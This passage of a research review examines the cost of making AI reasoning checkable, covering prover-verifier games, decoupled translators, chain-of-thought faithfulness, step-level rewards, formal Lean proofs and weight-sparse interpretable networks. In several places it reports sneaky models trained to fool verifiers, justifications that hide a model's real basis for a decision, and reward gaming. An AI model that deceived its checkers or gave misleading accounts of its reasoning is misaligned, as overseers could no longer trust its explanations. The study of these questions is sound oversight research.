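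The tandem senior scored 0.7 points below the best ordinary model when working alone. The standard errors are about 2 points, so this is consistent with either no loss or a loss of a few points. The strong penalty made the model's text more predictable but lowered its score by more than 5 points. Stopping ordinary training early produced slightly more predictable text than tandem training did, with a score about 2.4 points below the best ordinary model. Tandem training stands out mainly in how little the senior loses when the junior takes turns. It took 9.4 hours, about 20% longer than the 7.8 hours for the best ordinary model.

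The near-zero loss in accuracy does not overturn the 2024 result, because the legibility requirement in tandem training is easier to meet. The junior started as an exact copy of the senior, whereas OpenAI's verifier had about a thousandth of its prover's compute. Jiao and colleagues measured legibility only with this junior, not with people. They also caution that a successful joint solution does not prove that the junior understood the senior's reasoning, because the junior might have corrected an error or solved part of the problem independently. Tandem training rewards text that a weaker model can continue to a right answer, but it has no sneaky role to test whether that model would reject a convincing wrong one.

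## Solving first and writing the checkable version afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve a problem and another rewrite the solution, so that legibility would reduce accuracy less. They also suggested this for safety, because training a model's own chain of thought to satisfy a checker might teach the model to hide its intentions. With a separate rewriter, the chain of thought doesn't need this training. Kim and Lee, of the South Korean university KAIST, built such a system in February 2026 and called the method a decoupled prover-verifier game. They revised their paper in June.

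### Separating right answers from checkable ones

Kim and Lee first train a *solver* only to get answers right, then freeze it. A *faithful translator* reads the problem and the solver's working and writes a clear proof of the solver's answer. A *sneaky translator* reads the same material plus the true answer, and writes a convincing proof of a wrong one. Having the true answer lets it avoid that answer without solving the problem. Both translators are the same model with different instructions. A smaller verifier reads each proof and estimates whether its final answer is right.

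The aim is a translator and a verifier that meet three conditions. Kim and Lee's weaker version of completeness requires only that the verifier accept the correct translations, not that every problem be answered correctly. Their soundness condition is stricter than the earlier one because the verifier must reject every text with a wrong answer, whichever model wrote it. The third condition, *faithfulness*, here means only that the translation's final answer matches the solver's.

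Suppose a solver gets 57 out of 100 problems right. The system is fully checkable if the verifier accepts the 57 right answers and rejects the 43 wrong ones. A solver that got every problem wrong would also meet the completeness condition, because the verifier would have no right answers to accept. Accuracy therefore has to come entirely from the solver.

Kim and Lee prove that, for a solver of any quality, their game is at equilibrium exactly when all three conditions hold. Translation therefore doesn't reduce accuracy at equilibrium. The proof again assumes a verifier that can reach zero error, so there may still be right answers that a small verifier can never be made to accept.

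### What the translator earns

In the theory, the faithful translator always gets more reward for keeping the solver's answer than for changing it, and still more if the proof convinces the verifier. So when the solver is wrong, the faithful translator is rewarded for the same thing as the sneaky one, getting a wrong answer past the verifier. This does no harm at equilibrium because the verifier rejects wrong answers from both, but a verifier still in training might not.

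Kim and Lee used a different reward in practice. For each solver solution and role, the translator writes four versions. The training program rescales the four verifier scores to an average of zero and a variance of one, then assigns rewards. The table shows this calculation for a made-up set of four scores, assuming that each version gives the kind of answer its role requires.

| Rescaled verifier score | Faithful, solver right | Faithful, solver wrong | Sneaky |
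|---|---|---|---|
| +1.44 | +1.44 | −1.44 | +1.44 |
| +0.36 | +0.36 | −0.36 | +0.36 |
| −0.60 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.20 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

A version earns −2, whatever its score, if the sneaky translator gives the true answer or the faithful translator gives any answer other than the solver's, even a correct one that replaces a mistake. Because the faithful translator may not correct the solver's errors, the whole system can be no more accurate than the solver, apart from slips.

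When the solver is wrong, the sign of the reward flips, so a very convincing proof earns less than a mildly convincing one. An unconvincing proof still earns the least, because a below-average score carries a flat penalty of 2. The penalty for persuading the verifier is always smaller than that, since a rescaled score can't exceed about 1.7 with four versions. The flipped sign therefore weakens the incentive to argue for wrong answers but doesn't reverse it. The translator also has to work out whether the solver was right, because its instructions don't include this.

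### Accuracy after translation

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat as both the solver and the translator, and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. They had used the same models to reproduce the original game. They took 16,000 problems from GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged version of GSM8K, and gave half to the solver and translator and half to the verifier. After training the solver, they ran eight rounds of the game and tested every system on 1,024 new problems.

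| System | Accuracy | Share of the solver's gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% | – |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% | 100% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% | 99.8% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% | 27% |

Correctness training raised accuracy by 47.4 points, and the system with a translator kept 47.3 of them. On a test of this size, the 0.1-point difference between the solver and its translations is about one problem.

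### Whether the cost has disappeared

The translator keeps almost all of the solver's accuracy, but this is easy because its instructions include the solver's final answer and tell it to end with that answer. A short program that pasted the solver's answer under any text would score 57.0%. The result shows that the translator learned to copy an answer reliably. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) reports that models given another model's complete reasoning come close to that model's accuracy. The average gap was 0.17 points on competition mathematics, 0.46 on a broad test of knowledge and 3.63 on logic puzzles.

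Any loss from translation would appear as right answers that the verifier rejects. If the verifier accepted 70% of the correct translations, the system's accuracy would still be 56.9%, but only about 40% of all problems would end with an answer that was both right and accepted. A fair comparison with the ordinary game would use this lower percentage, at the same rate of wrong answers accepted for both methods. Kim and Lee give no test results for the verifier, so the percentage is unknown for either method.

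They also did not test legibility with people. Their evidence that the proofs became easier to check is that the sneaky translator needed more training steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and that the faithful translator's proofs became shorter and better organized. One of their examples casts doubt on whether shorter proofs are easier to check. The problem is to find how many books a library lends in total if it lends 42 one day and three times as many the next. The trained solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168, which is correct. By round 8, the faithful translator gives the 42 and the 126 and then writes "Answer: 168", leaving out the addition. The sneaky translator's proof from the same round has the same two steps but ends with 126. The reader has to do the addition to tell which proof is correct, although the solver had written it out. This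 makes the translation harder to check than the original, though a single example cannot show how often this happens.

Research on weaker readers also gives reason to doubt that brevity helps. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models progressively longer portions of the reasoning of 12 larger ones and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens of reasoning and ranked seventh for usefulness to the small models, while OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 and ranked second. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was also among the four most accurate, ranked first.

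Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary game's prover did no private reasoning before writing its proof, which may also have made the game an unfairly weak baseline. Their own system could write up to 2,048 tokens of working and then up to 2,048 more of proof. Testing an ordinary prover with a hidden scratchpad of the same length would separate the benefit of a second model from that of thinking first, but they leave this to future work. Much of their system's 35-point advantage over the ordinary game could also come from a poor reproduction of that game, since OpenAI's original prover kept a much larger share of the accuracy gain.

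The experiment is also a poor guide to current systems, because it used an old model and grade-school problems that need only a few lines of working. Rewriting a long solution to a research problem might require a translator nearly as capable as the solver. Kim and Lee tried a smaller verifier, with 0.5 billion parameters, only in a preliminary run and saw little improvement in legibility. They did not vary the size of the solver, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether the burden of using a translator grows with scale.

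Every translated answer requires a second model run. If the proof is as long as the solution and both models are the same size, the computation spent on writing roughly doubles, which is a 100% tax on Leike's measure. The overhead is smaller when the proof is shorter than the solution. A 500-token proof of a 10,000-token solution adds 5% to the tokens written, plus the computation needed to read the solution. A developer could also run the translator only when somebody wants to check an answer. Training the translator and verifier over several rounds adds to the cost of development.

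### A justification and a record

The translator's proof is a reason to believe the answer, but the solver may have reached it another way. Kim and Lee instruct the translator to use the same reasoning as the scratchpad, but the reward depends only on whether the final answers match. If the solver guessed correctly or remembered the answer from its training data, the translator can still earn full reward for a derivation that the solver never performed.

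Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure the two properties separately. To find out whether a model relied on its reasoning, they cut the text off after k of its T tokens and ask the model to answer at once. Let p_k be the probability it then gives to its eventual answer, and p_T the probability after the full text. The *causal importance* of the reasoning is

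CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where the sum runs over every cut-off point and JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different the two probabilities are. A CIR near zero means that the model had in effect chosen its answer before it wrote anything. To measure *sufficiency*, they delete the answer from the reasoning and ask another model to supply it, once with the original question in view and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

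Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only right answers. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. On 18, causal importance ended below 0.1. Where both measures ended very low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well. So even a model's own chain of thought can be a justification that the model didn't use to reach its answer. A translator's proof is certainly one, because the solver had finished before the translator began.

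Whether it matters that the checkable version was written afterwards depends on the reader's purpose. An engineer who wants to know if a calculation is right can check the proof and ignore where it came from, and the same is true of a mathematical theorem or a timetable that must avoid clashes. But suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, and a translator justifies the refusal by the applicant's income. The income may be low enough to support the decision, but an auditor looking for discrimination would learn nothing from the justification. Someone who wants to predict how the model will treat the next applicant, or find out whether it is cheating, also needs evidence of how the model reaches its decisions.

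The solver's working is the better source for those purposes, and the decoupled design leaves it untouched. The working is also useful to someone who only wants the right answer, because abandoned attempts and contradictions can be signs of error that a translator would remove. In practice, many users never see the original working. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their comparison because the providers supplied only summaries of those models' reasoning.

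### Other ways to write for a weaker reader

Yu and colleagues also tried to get both properties from a single model, without a translator. They added either the sufficiency score or the causal-importance score to the reward for right answers. Adding either score generally improved both measures, and final accuracy stayed level with that of a model rewarded for right answers alone. This is evidence that the legibility tax is avoidable, but their requirement was easier to meet than Kim and Lee's. They deliberately used a strong model, GPT-4o mini, to test sufficiency, and their setup included no adversary to try to fool it.

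Other researchers rewrite reasoning so that small models can learn from it. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes a teacher model that is given a question and its solution and has to explain how to get from one to the other. The teacher gets more reward when its explanation makes the solution more probable to a student model. It loses reward for steps that look likely only to a reader who already knows the solution, which discourages it from just repeating the answer. In *Enhancing Reasoning Abilities of Small LLMs with Cognitive Alignment* (2025), a large model adds missing steps where reasoning is too brief for a small model and simplifies it where it is too hard. The large model then judges whether the small one could reach the answer from the new version. Solutions that still fail after three rewrites are removed from the training data. Removing them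 is reasonable for teaching, but a system that has to justify every answer cannot discard the ones it fails to explain.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) trains the solver directly instead of relying on a separate translator. The training program cuts off the solver's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length, and the solver earns a bonus if another model can continue from there to the right answer. As in tandem training, a different model has to be able to use the solver's own reasoning, so the solver loses the freedom that a translator was meant to protect.

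Rewriting can also aim to show how the model behaves, rather than that its answer is correct. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a rewriter sees a model's reasoning on a question and on an altered version of that question, then revises the first piece of reasoning so that a reader could predict the model's answer to the altered question. For the loan model, a successful rewrite would let the reader predict that the same applicant with a different postcode would get the loan. A correct proof that the applicant's income was too low would fail that test.

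## Training models to write proofs that can be checked step by step

In the prover-verifier games, the main goal was a correct answer, and a clear argument was an additional requirement. In theorem proving, the argument is itself the output, and a proof that nobody can check has little value. Requiring legibility should therefore be less likely to reduce capability in theorem proving than in other tasks.

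### Rewarding the answer and rewarding the steps

Outcome-based training rewards a model for its final answer, while process-based training rewards it for each step of its reasoning. Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven. An answer-level reward gives all ten steps the same bad mark, so the model needs many examples to learn which step was at fault. A step-level reward gives credit for the first six steps and marks the seventh as wrong. An answer-level reward also gives full marks to a solution that reaches the right answer by accident. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which a model calculates how many face masks a man uses in two days. The model multiplied six masks a day by two because "there are 2 days in a day", and got the correct answer, 12.

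Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared answer-based and process-based training on GSM8K, using a model with 70 billion parameters. In answer-based training, the model learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer. In process-based training, it learned to imitate solutions written by people. They also trained graders to choose among 96 attempts at each problem. An *answer grader* learned to predict whether the final answer was right, and a *step grader* learned from human marks on individual steps. Without a grader, the system chose the most common answer. Annotators then looked for wrong steps in solutions whose final answers were right.

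| Training | How the system chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answer-based | Answer grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Answer grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Step grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning from the answer grader | Answer grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |
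| Imitation, then reinforcement learning from the step grader | Step grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The models with sounder steps were no less accurate, but they needed far more human work because a written solution contains hundreds of tokens and a final answer only one to four. The step figures are also rough, since the 19.8% would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both annotators saw it and 31.7% if one was enough.

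Surprisingly, the answer grader's predictions agreed more often with the human marks on steps (85%) than with the labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than computing the answer internally. They warn that this may hold only in subjects like mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for step-level labels on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. OpenAI's labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The step grader trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied the probabilities to score the whole solution, so ten steps at 95% each would score about 60%. When this grader chose among many GPT-4 solutions to each problem, its choices were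 correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step grader reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two large graders had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, using a large step grader instead of human labellers. Step-level labels gave better results at every quantity of data.

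The paper called this a negative alignment tax. But the model that wrote the solutions was never trained on the grader's feedback, so nothing required it to write differently. The experiment shows that step-level labels produce a better grader, but it doesn't show what happens when a model has to satisfy that grader.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. Reinforcement learning on final answers became the usual way to train reasoning models, and it brought leading models close to full marks in competitions that grade only the answer. Automatic labelling has also overtaken human labelling. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes 152,000 step labels made with the help of a proof-checking program and no human annotators. A small verifier trained on them labelled 74.7% of steps correctly on the project's own test set, compared with 60.3% for the same model trained on OpenAI's human labels. It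 also did better on three of four outside benchmarks.

### A model that grades its own proofs

Many theorems have no final answer to compare with a key, so a system trained to prove them needs a grader that can read. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained one at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier reads a proof without a reference solution, lists the faults it finds and gives a score s′. If the mathematicians' score was s, its reward is

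1 − |s′ − s|

Under this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof the right low score earns full marks even if the faults it lists don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a *meta-verifier* to judge whether the listed faults are real and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that judgement. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. The meta-verifier itself produced those quality ratings, so they may overstate the quality of analyses from a verifier trained to get high ratings from it.

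The prover starts from the verifier's weights. Before this stage of training, a prover asked to assess its own work tended to declare it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues made it write a proof followed by a critique in the verifier's format. The total reward is

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of own score) × (quality of critique)

and is zero if the format is wrong. The table works this out for several cases, assuming full marks for the critique wherever the model's own score is accurate.

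| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model is rewarded for admitting that its proof is flawed, but it gets a far larger reward for finding the flaw and fixing it. As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder for people to label, so Shao and colleagues had the verifier check each new proof many times and kept the faults that the meta-verifier confirmed in most of its own checks. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training.

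The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs. These results took a great deal of computation. For each problem, the system wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses before any revision. It could then run up to 16 more rounds, each of which could add 512 revised proofs.

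*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system, built from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, that competed officially in 2026 and scored 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal threshold. Its reinforcement learning largely followed DeepSeek's reward but changed the weight on self-criticism from 0.24 to zero. During the contest, separate verification runs still checked every proof and supplied criticism for the next attempt. Rewarding a model for finding errors in its own proofs is therefore not essential at this level, but comparing the two systems cannot show whether it helps, because they were built on different models.

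The official marking also showed that the verifiers were too generous. They gave the six submissions a total of roughly 32 points, and a separate jury of models agreed. All of the excess came from Problems 3 and 6, which the human graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the excess to a blind spot that model graders share. If so, having them read the same proof more times would not correct it. Unlike OpenAI's game, neither project trained its verifier against a deliberately deceptive prover.

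### Proofs that a program can check

A proof assistant such as Lean removes the doubt about whether the grader judged a proof correctly. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules, so a confident tone can't affect the result. But the author also can't skip steps with words like "clearly" or "similarly", and has to express every definition and minor step in terms of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

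*MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how hard it is to write proofs that can be checked step by step by testing the same models on 200 theorems in both ordinary language and Lean. The theorems come from mathematical analysis, the study of limits and continuity. Half are at undergraduate level and half come from doctoral qualifying exams. The models had one try at each informal proof and 32 tries at each formal one.

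| Model | Undergraduate, informal | Undergraduate, Lean | Doctoral, informal | Doctoral, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90% | 1% | 75% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 85% | 7% | 66% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 66% | 1% | 42% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 graded the informal proofs, and lenient grading may have inflated their scores. But leniency could hardly explain the gap, because almost all of GLM-5.1's 90 accepted undergraduate proofs would have to be wrong. Pu and colleagues don't compare the computation used, so these results don't give a compute multiplier. However, the formal scores were still far lower even with 32 times as many tries.

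The most common failures were unfinished proofs and appeals to Mathlib theorems that don't exist. These suggest that part of the gap comes from lack of practice with Lean. Nemotron-3-Nano, a much smaller model whose training included many Lean proofs, scored 4% at undergraduate level. The best specialist prover scored 9%. GPT-5.5 had the highest score of any model in eight tries, with 16% at undergraduate level and 5% at doctoral level.

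The gap looks very different on olympiad problems. In 2024, formal methods led the field, and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together finished one point below gold at the IMO. In 2025, the best informal systems, from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, solved five of the six problems. Shao and colleagues report that Seed-Prover, which writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five. By that count the best formal and informal systems were level, though they were different models with no common compute budget. The 2026 results in analysis show that this parity on contest problems, many of which are in areas that are easier to formalize, doesn't extend to university mathematics. Nobody ran the same test a year earlier, so the results don't show that the gap has widened again.

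Models do better in Lean when they solve the problem in ordinary language first. In *MathCoPilot* (2026), writing an informal proof before translating it into Lean raised the number of successful Lean proofs from 10 to 20 out of 63. The method is the same as solving first and rewriting afterwards, except that Lean either accepts or rejects the rewritten proof.

Even a proof that passes may prove the wrong theorem, so a person still has to read the statement, even if nobody has to read the proof. One of Pu and colleagues' doctoral problems asks for a proof that a closed convex set in a certain kind of space has a point nearest to any given point. The claim is false if the set is empty. The exam doesn't state that condition, but their Lean version does. A model that translates a theorem into Lean has to catch such omissions, and Lean gives no warning when the translation changes the meaning.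 *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) reports that, on statements from real research projects, one specialist model's output compiled 78% of the time but agreed with the ordinary-language original only 30% of the time.

### Whether high scores mean that there is no cost

A model that wins a gold medal with checkable proofs is very capable, but it may still have lost some capability by learning to write them. Testing this would require comparing it with a matched copy trained equally hard for answers alone, and no known experiment has done so for a self-verifying proof model. Shao and colleagues compare their model with other companies' models, which differ in size, data and training. In one of those comparisons, their own verifier graded the proofs.

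Smaller experiments come closer, and their results depend heavily on the grader. *ScalePRM* (2025) compares models trained by reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. Rewarding correct final answers gave an average accuracy of 38%. A step-level grader that wrote out its reasons before judging raised this to 41.1%, but one that judged the steps directly lowered it to 34.0%.

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Rewarding steps that matched the reference calculations gave 63.7% accuracy, ten points more than rewarding answers. But on a sample of 45 problems, only 22% of the step-rewarded model's reasoning was logically valid, against 40% for the answer-rewarded model. The step-rewarded model had learned to produce long strings of calculations that were individually correct but contradicted or repeated each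 other. A mixture of 90% step reward and 10% answer reward gave 61.1% accuracy and 60% valid reasoning. The sample was small and the model very small. Still, rewarding steps alone made the model more accurate and its arguments worse, so the accuracy gain isn't evidence that reasoning can be made legible without losing capability.

The effect of answer-only training on written reasoning also varies between studies, which makes it a less stable baseline. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), a model rewarded only for answers to a puzzle about number sequences stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the same kind of reward raised accuracy on the hardest MATH problems from 11% to 56% and made the reasoning more complete and more important to the answer. If training on hard problems already moves a model towards sound steps, requiring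 such steps should reduce its capability only slightly.

Step-level feedback can also speed up learning. When every attempt at a hard problem fails, an all-or-nothing reward gives the model nothing to learn from, while a reward for partial progress can still rank the failures. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) tests this on programs that come with machine-checked proofs of correctness. A model rewarded for each condition it proved succeeded at writing such programs 93.5% of the time, compared with 71.0% for a model rewarded only when it proved all of them. Both models had to produce checkable code, so the 22.5-point difference measures the benefit of detailed feedback, not the capability lost by requiring checkability.

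Some of the burden is extra computing rather than lower accuracy. A program can compare two numbers with almost no computing, whereas grading a proof requires running a large model. In Moshkov and colleagues' reinforcement learning, the models that judged proofs used only 16 of 272 computing nodes, or about 6%. The overhead is larger when the trained model is used. Their contest run generated about 2.31 billion tokens for six problems, many of them to read and revise proofs. A model that gives only final answers might also have improved with the same amount of computing, but nobody has tested how much.

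### Work without a standard of proof

Proof is an unusually favourable case because the legibility requirement is nearly the same as the performance measure. A model that finds the right idea but can't justify it fails at both. Mathematicians also largely agree on what counts as a gap, so a few experts can label proofs to train a verifier. But whether a proof is legible still depends on the reader. DeepSeek's verifier started from the same weights as its prover, or nearly the same, and it may accept proofs that are far too hard for a weaker model or a person without mathematical training to follow.

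Outside mathematics, good outcomes don't always come from good steps. Uesato and colleagues point out that an assistant may get higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users. Forbidding manipulation would lower the ratings, but the rule would be there to prevent ratings gained that way. It is harder to judge whether a loss in performance would be acceptable in their example of chip design. Engineers can measure a layout's area and power consumption without understanding why it works. To reward each design decision, they would need to know which decisions are good, and a system trained on their judgement might never find a better layout that none of them could explain.

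## Networks trained with most of their weights set to zero

Lean can confirm every step of a proof without revealing anything about the computation that produced it. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to reverse-engineer a network's computation into algorithms a person can follow. This is very hard in ordinary networks, so some researchers train networks that are easier to understand and accept that these networks may perform worse.

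### Why ordinary networks are hard to read

A neuron in a language model multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number. Neurons that each stood for one feature of the text, such as "inside a quotation", would be convenient, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that they seem to be rare in large language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that might respond to city names, date formats and pieces of computer code. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

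The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Suppose a network has two numbers to represent five features. It could use one number for each of two features and drop the other three, or it could represent all five as directions in a plane, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is present, its two nearest neighbours also seem present at about 31% strength (the cosine of 72 degrees), which a simple threshold can filter out. Serious errors arise only when features occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of inputs, this affects about 4% of a feature's appearances. The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* behaved similarly, keeping only the two most important of five features when features were common and storing more features than they had dimensions when features were rare.

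*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes how a network divides a limited number of dimensions among features. Each feature gets between zero and one dimension, and the total can't exceed the number available. Important features tend to get a whole dimension and unimportant ones get none. Features share dimensions only when a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for each of them. On this account, sharing uses the limited dimensions efficiently, and a network that has to stop sharing must either drop features or add dimensions.

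That predicts a loss of capability but not its size. Polysemantic neurons also appear in networks with spare capacity, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), and nobody has measured how much of the mixing in a trained model comes from a shortage of capacity and how much from other causes. Separating features that didn't need to share neurons might not reduce capability at all.

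### Training with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent the mixing by removing connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They trained transformers similar to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on Python code and forced nearly all of the weights to be exactly zero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, so a network that spreads one concept over many neurons uses up connections it needs elsewhere. An ordinary network, without forced zeros, is called *dense*.

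After every training step, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The network starts dense, and the program gradually reduces the number of weights it keeps, usually over the first half of the run. It still calculates an update for every weight, including the zeros, so a weight set to zero at one step can return later if its update is large enough to displace another. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A milder rule also sets the outputs of three-quarters of the neurons and other internal units to zero at any moment.

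Gao and colleagues left one part of the network dense, a table of how often each token follows every other token. A person can read the table easily, and with it the network doesn't have to use its few connections to memorize common pairs.

### Isolating the circuit for one task

A network with few connections can still be hard to read, so Gao and colleagues needed a way to measure readability. They wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform it.

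A circuit consists of nodes and edges. The nodes are individual neurons, individual attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer updates for each token. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, one neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

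The pruning program gives every node an on-off switch. It keeps the weights fixed and trains the switches to minimize a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes still on. An on-off switch has no slope for training to follow, so the program uses the slope of a smooth curve to calculate how to adjust each one. When a node is off, the program holds its output at its average over the training data, rather than at zero, so that it carries no information about the current input. This is called *mean ablation*. Pruning aims for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. The main measure of interpretability is the number of edges in these circuits, averaged over the 20 tasks.

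Mean ablation also tests whether the circuit is responsible for the behaviour. The circuits were both sufficient and necessary, because the model still did the task with everything outside the circuit frozen but failed when only the circuit was frozen.

### How one model closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In this code, an opening bracket and the quotation mark after it form a single token. Two neurons in the first layer respond to that token. One produces a "quote detector", which is positive for either kind of mark, and the other produces a "quote type", which is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.

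An attention head in a later layer does the rest. Attention lets the current token collect information from earlier ones. The match between the current token's *query* and an earlier token's *key* determines how much attention the earlier token gets, and the earlier token's *value* is the information it passes on. Here the quote detector serves as the key and the quote type as the value, so the head picks out the opening mark, skips the text in between and copies the quote type to the end of the string. The copied number favours a double mark if it is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

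The query seemed to be the same for any text. To check, Gao and colleagues replaced it with a constant throughout the training data, and the loss rose by only 0.000026 per token. Setting the query to zero raised the loss by 0.000147.

Researchers used a second circuit, which decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, to predict the model's mistakes. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and another compares the average with a threshold. If that is the algorithm, an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a simple list twice, and a very long nested list should dilute the average until the model closes it only once. Both predictions held in the full, unpruned model. Dense models of similar ability also made the long-list mistake, so studying the sparse model had revealed a weakness that ordinary models share.

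These are favourable examples. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks because their circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They could only partly explain the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. Finding circuits without a task to guide the search would be harder. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 such edges.

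### Sixteen times smaller, at least a hundred times the compute

When Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse and a dense model with comparable pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given level of task performance. These smaller circuits are easier to read, and the two models predict text about equally well. However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability.

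Even the lower figure is a 9,900% tax on running costs by Leike's measure, which is about the most he thought acceptable even for AI systems that do safety research. A thousandfold increase in training compute alone would mean a delay of about 4.3 years if compute grew fivefold a year, and the extra running cost would remain after that.

A network with so few connections takes more computing time to run than an ordinary one, partly because of the hardware. AI chips get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and these units can't skip scattered zeros. An H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip, can do about 989 trillion operations a second in those units and about 60 trillion in its other units. The slower units can skip the zeros, but they are faster overall only when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero. Training adds further inefficiency because the program still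 calculates updates for all the weights and many neurons become permanently inactive.

Some of this waste is avoidable. Gao and colleagues suggest better ways to choose which weights to keep and to revive inactive neurons, and they wrote faster routines that their training method couldn't yet use. But they argue that even purpose-built chips could never run scattered connections as efficiently as solid blocks, because the wiring needed to connect any number to any other takes up space on the chip. They conclude that such networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

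*the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post from the same project, calls the cost "terrible". It describes having to train a new model as a downside worth tolerating to get very clean circuits. On that view, the sparse models are tools for studying how transformers work and don't need to be commercially viable.

### A frontier that moves outward

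Gao and colleagues plotted capability, measured by pretraining loss, against interpretability, measured by circuit size. For models of a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse, so changing the number of nonzero weights moves a model along a frontier between capability and interpretability.

Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both capability and legibility. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of possible connections, so training has many more ways to place the same number of nonzero weights. It also doubles the number of neurons, so each neuron has, on average, half as many connections to explain.

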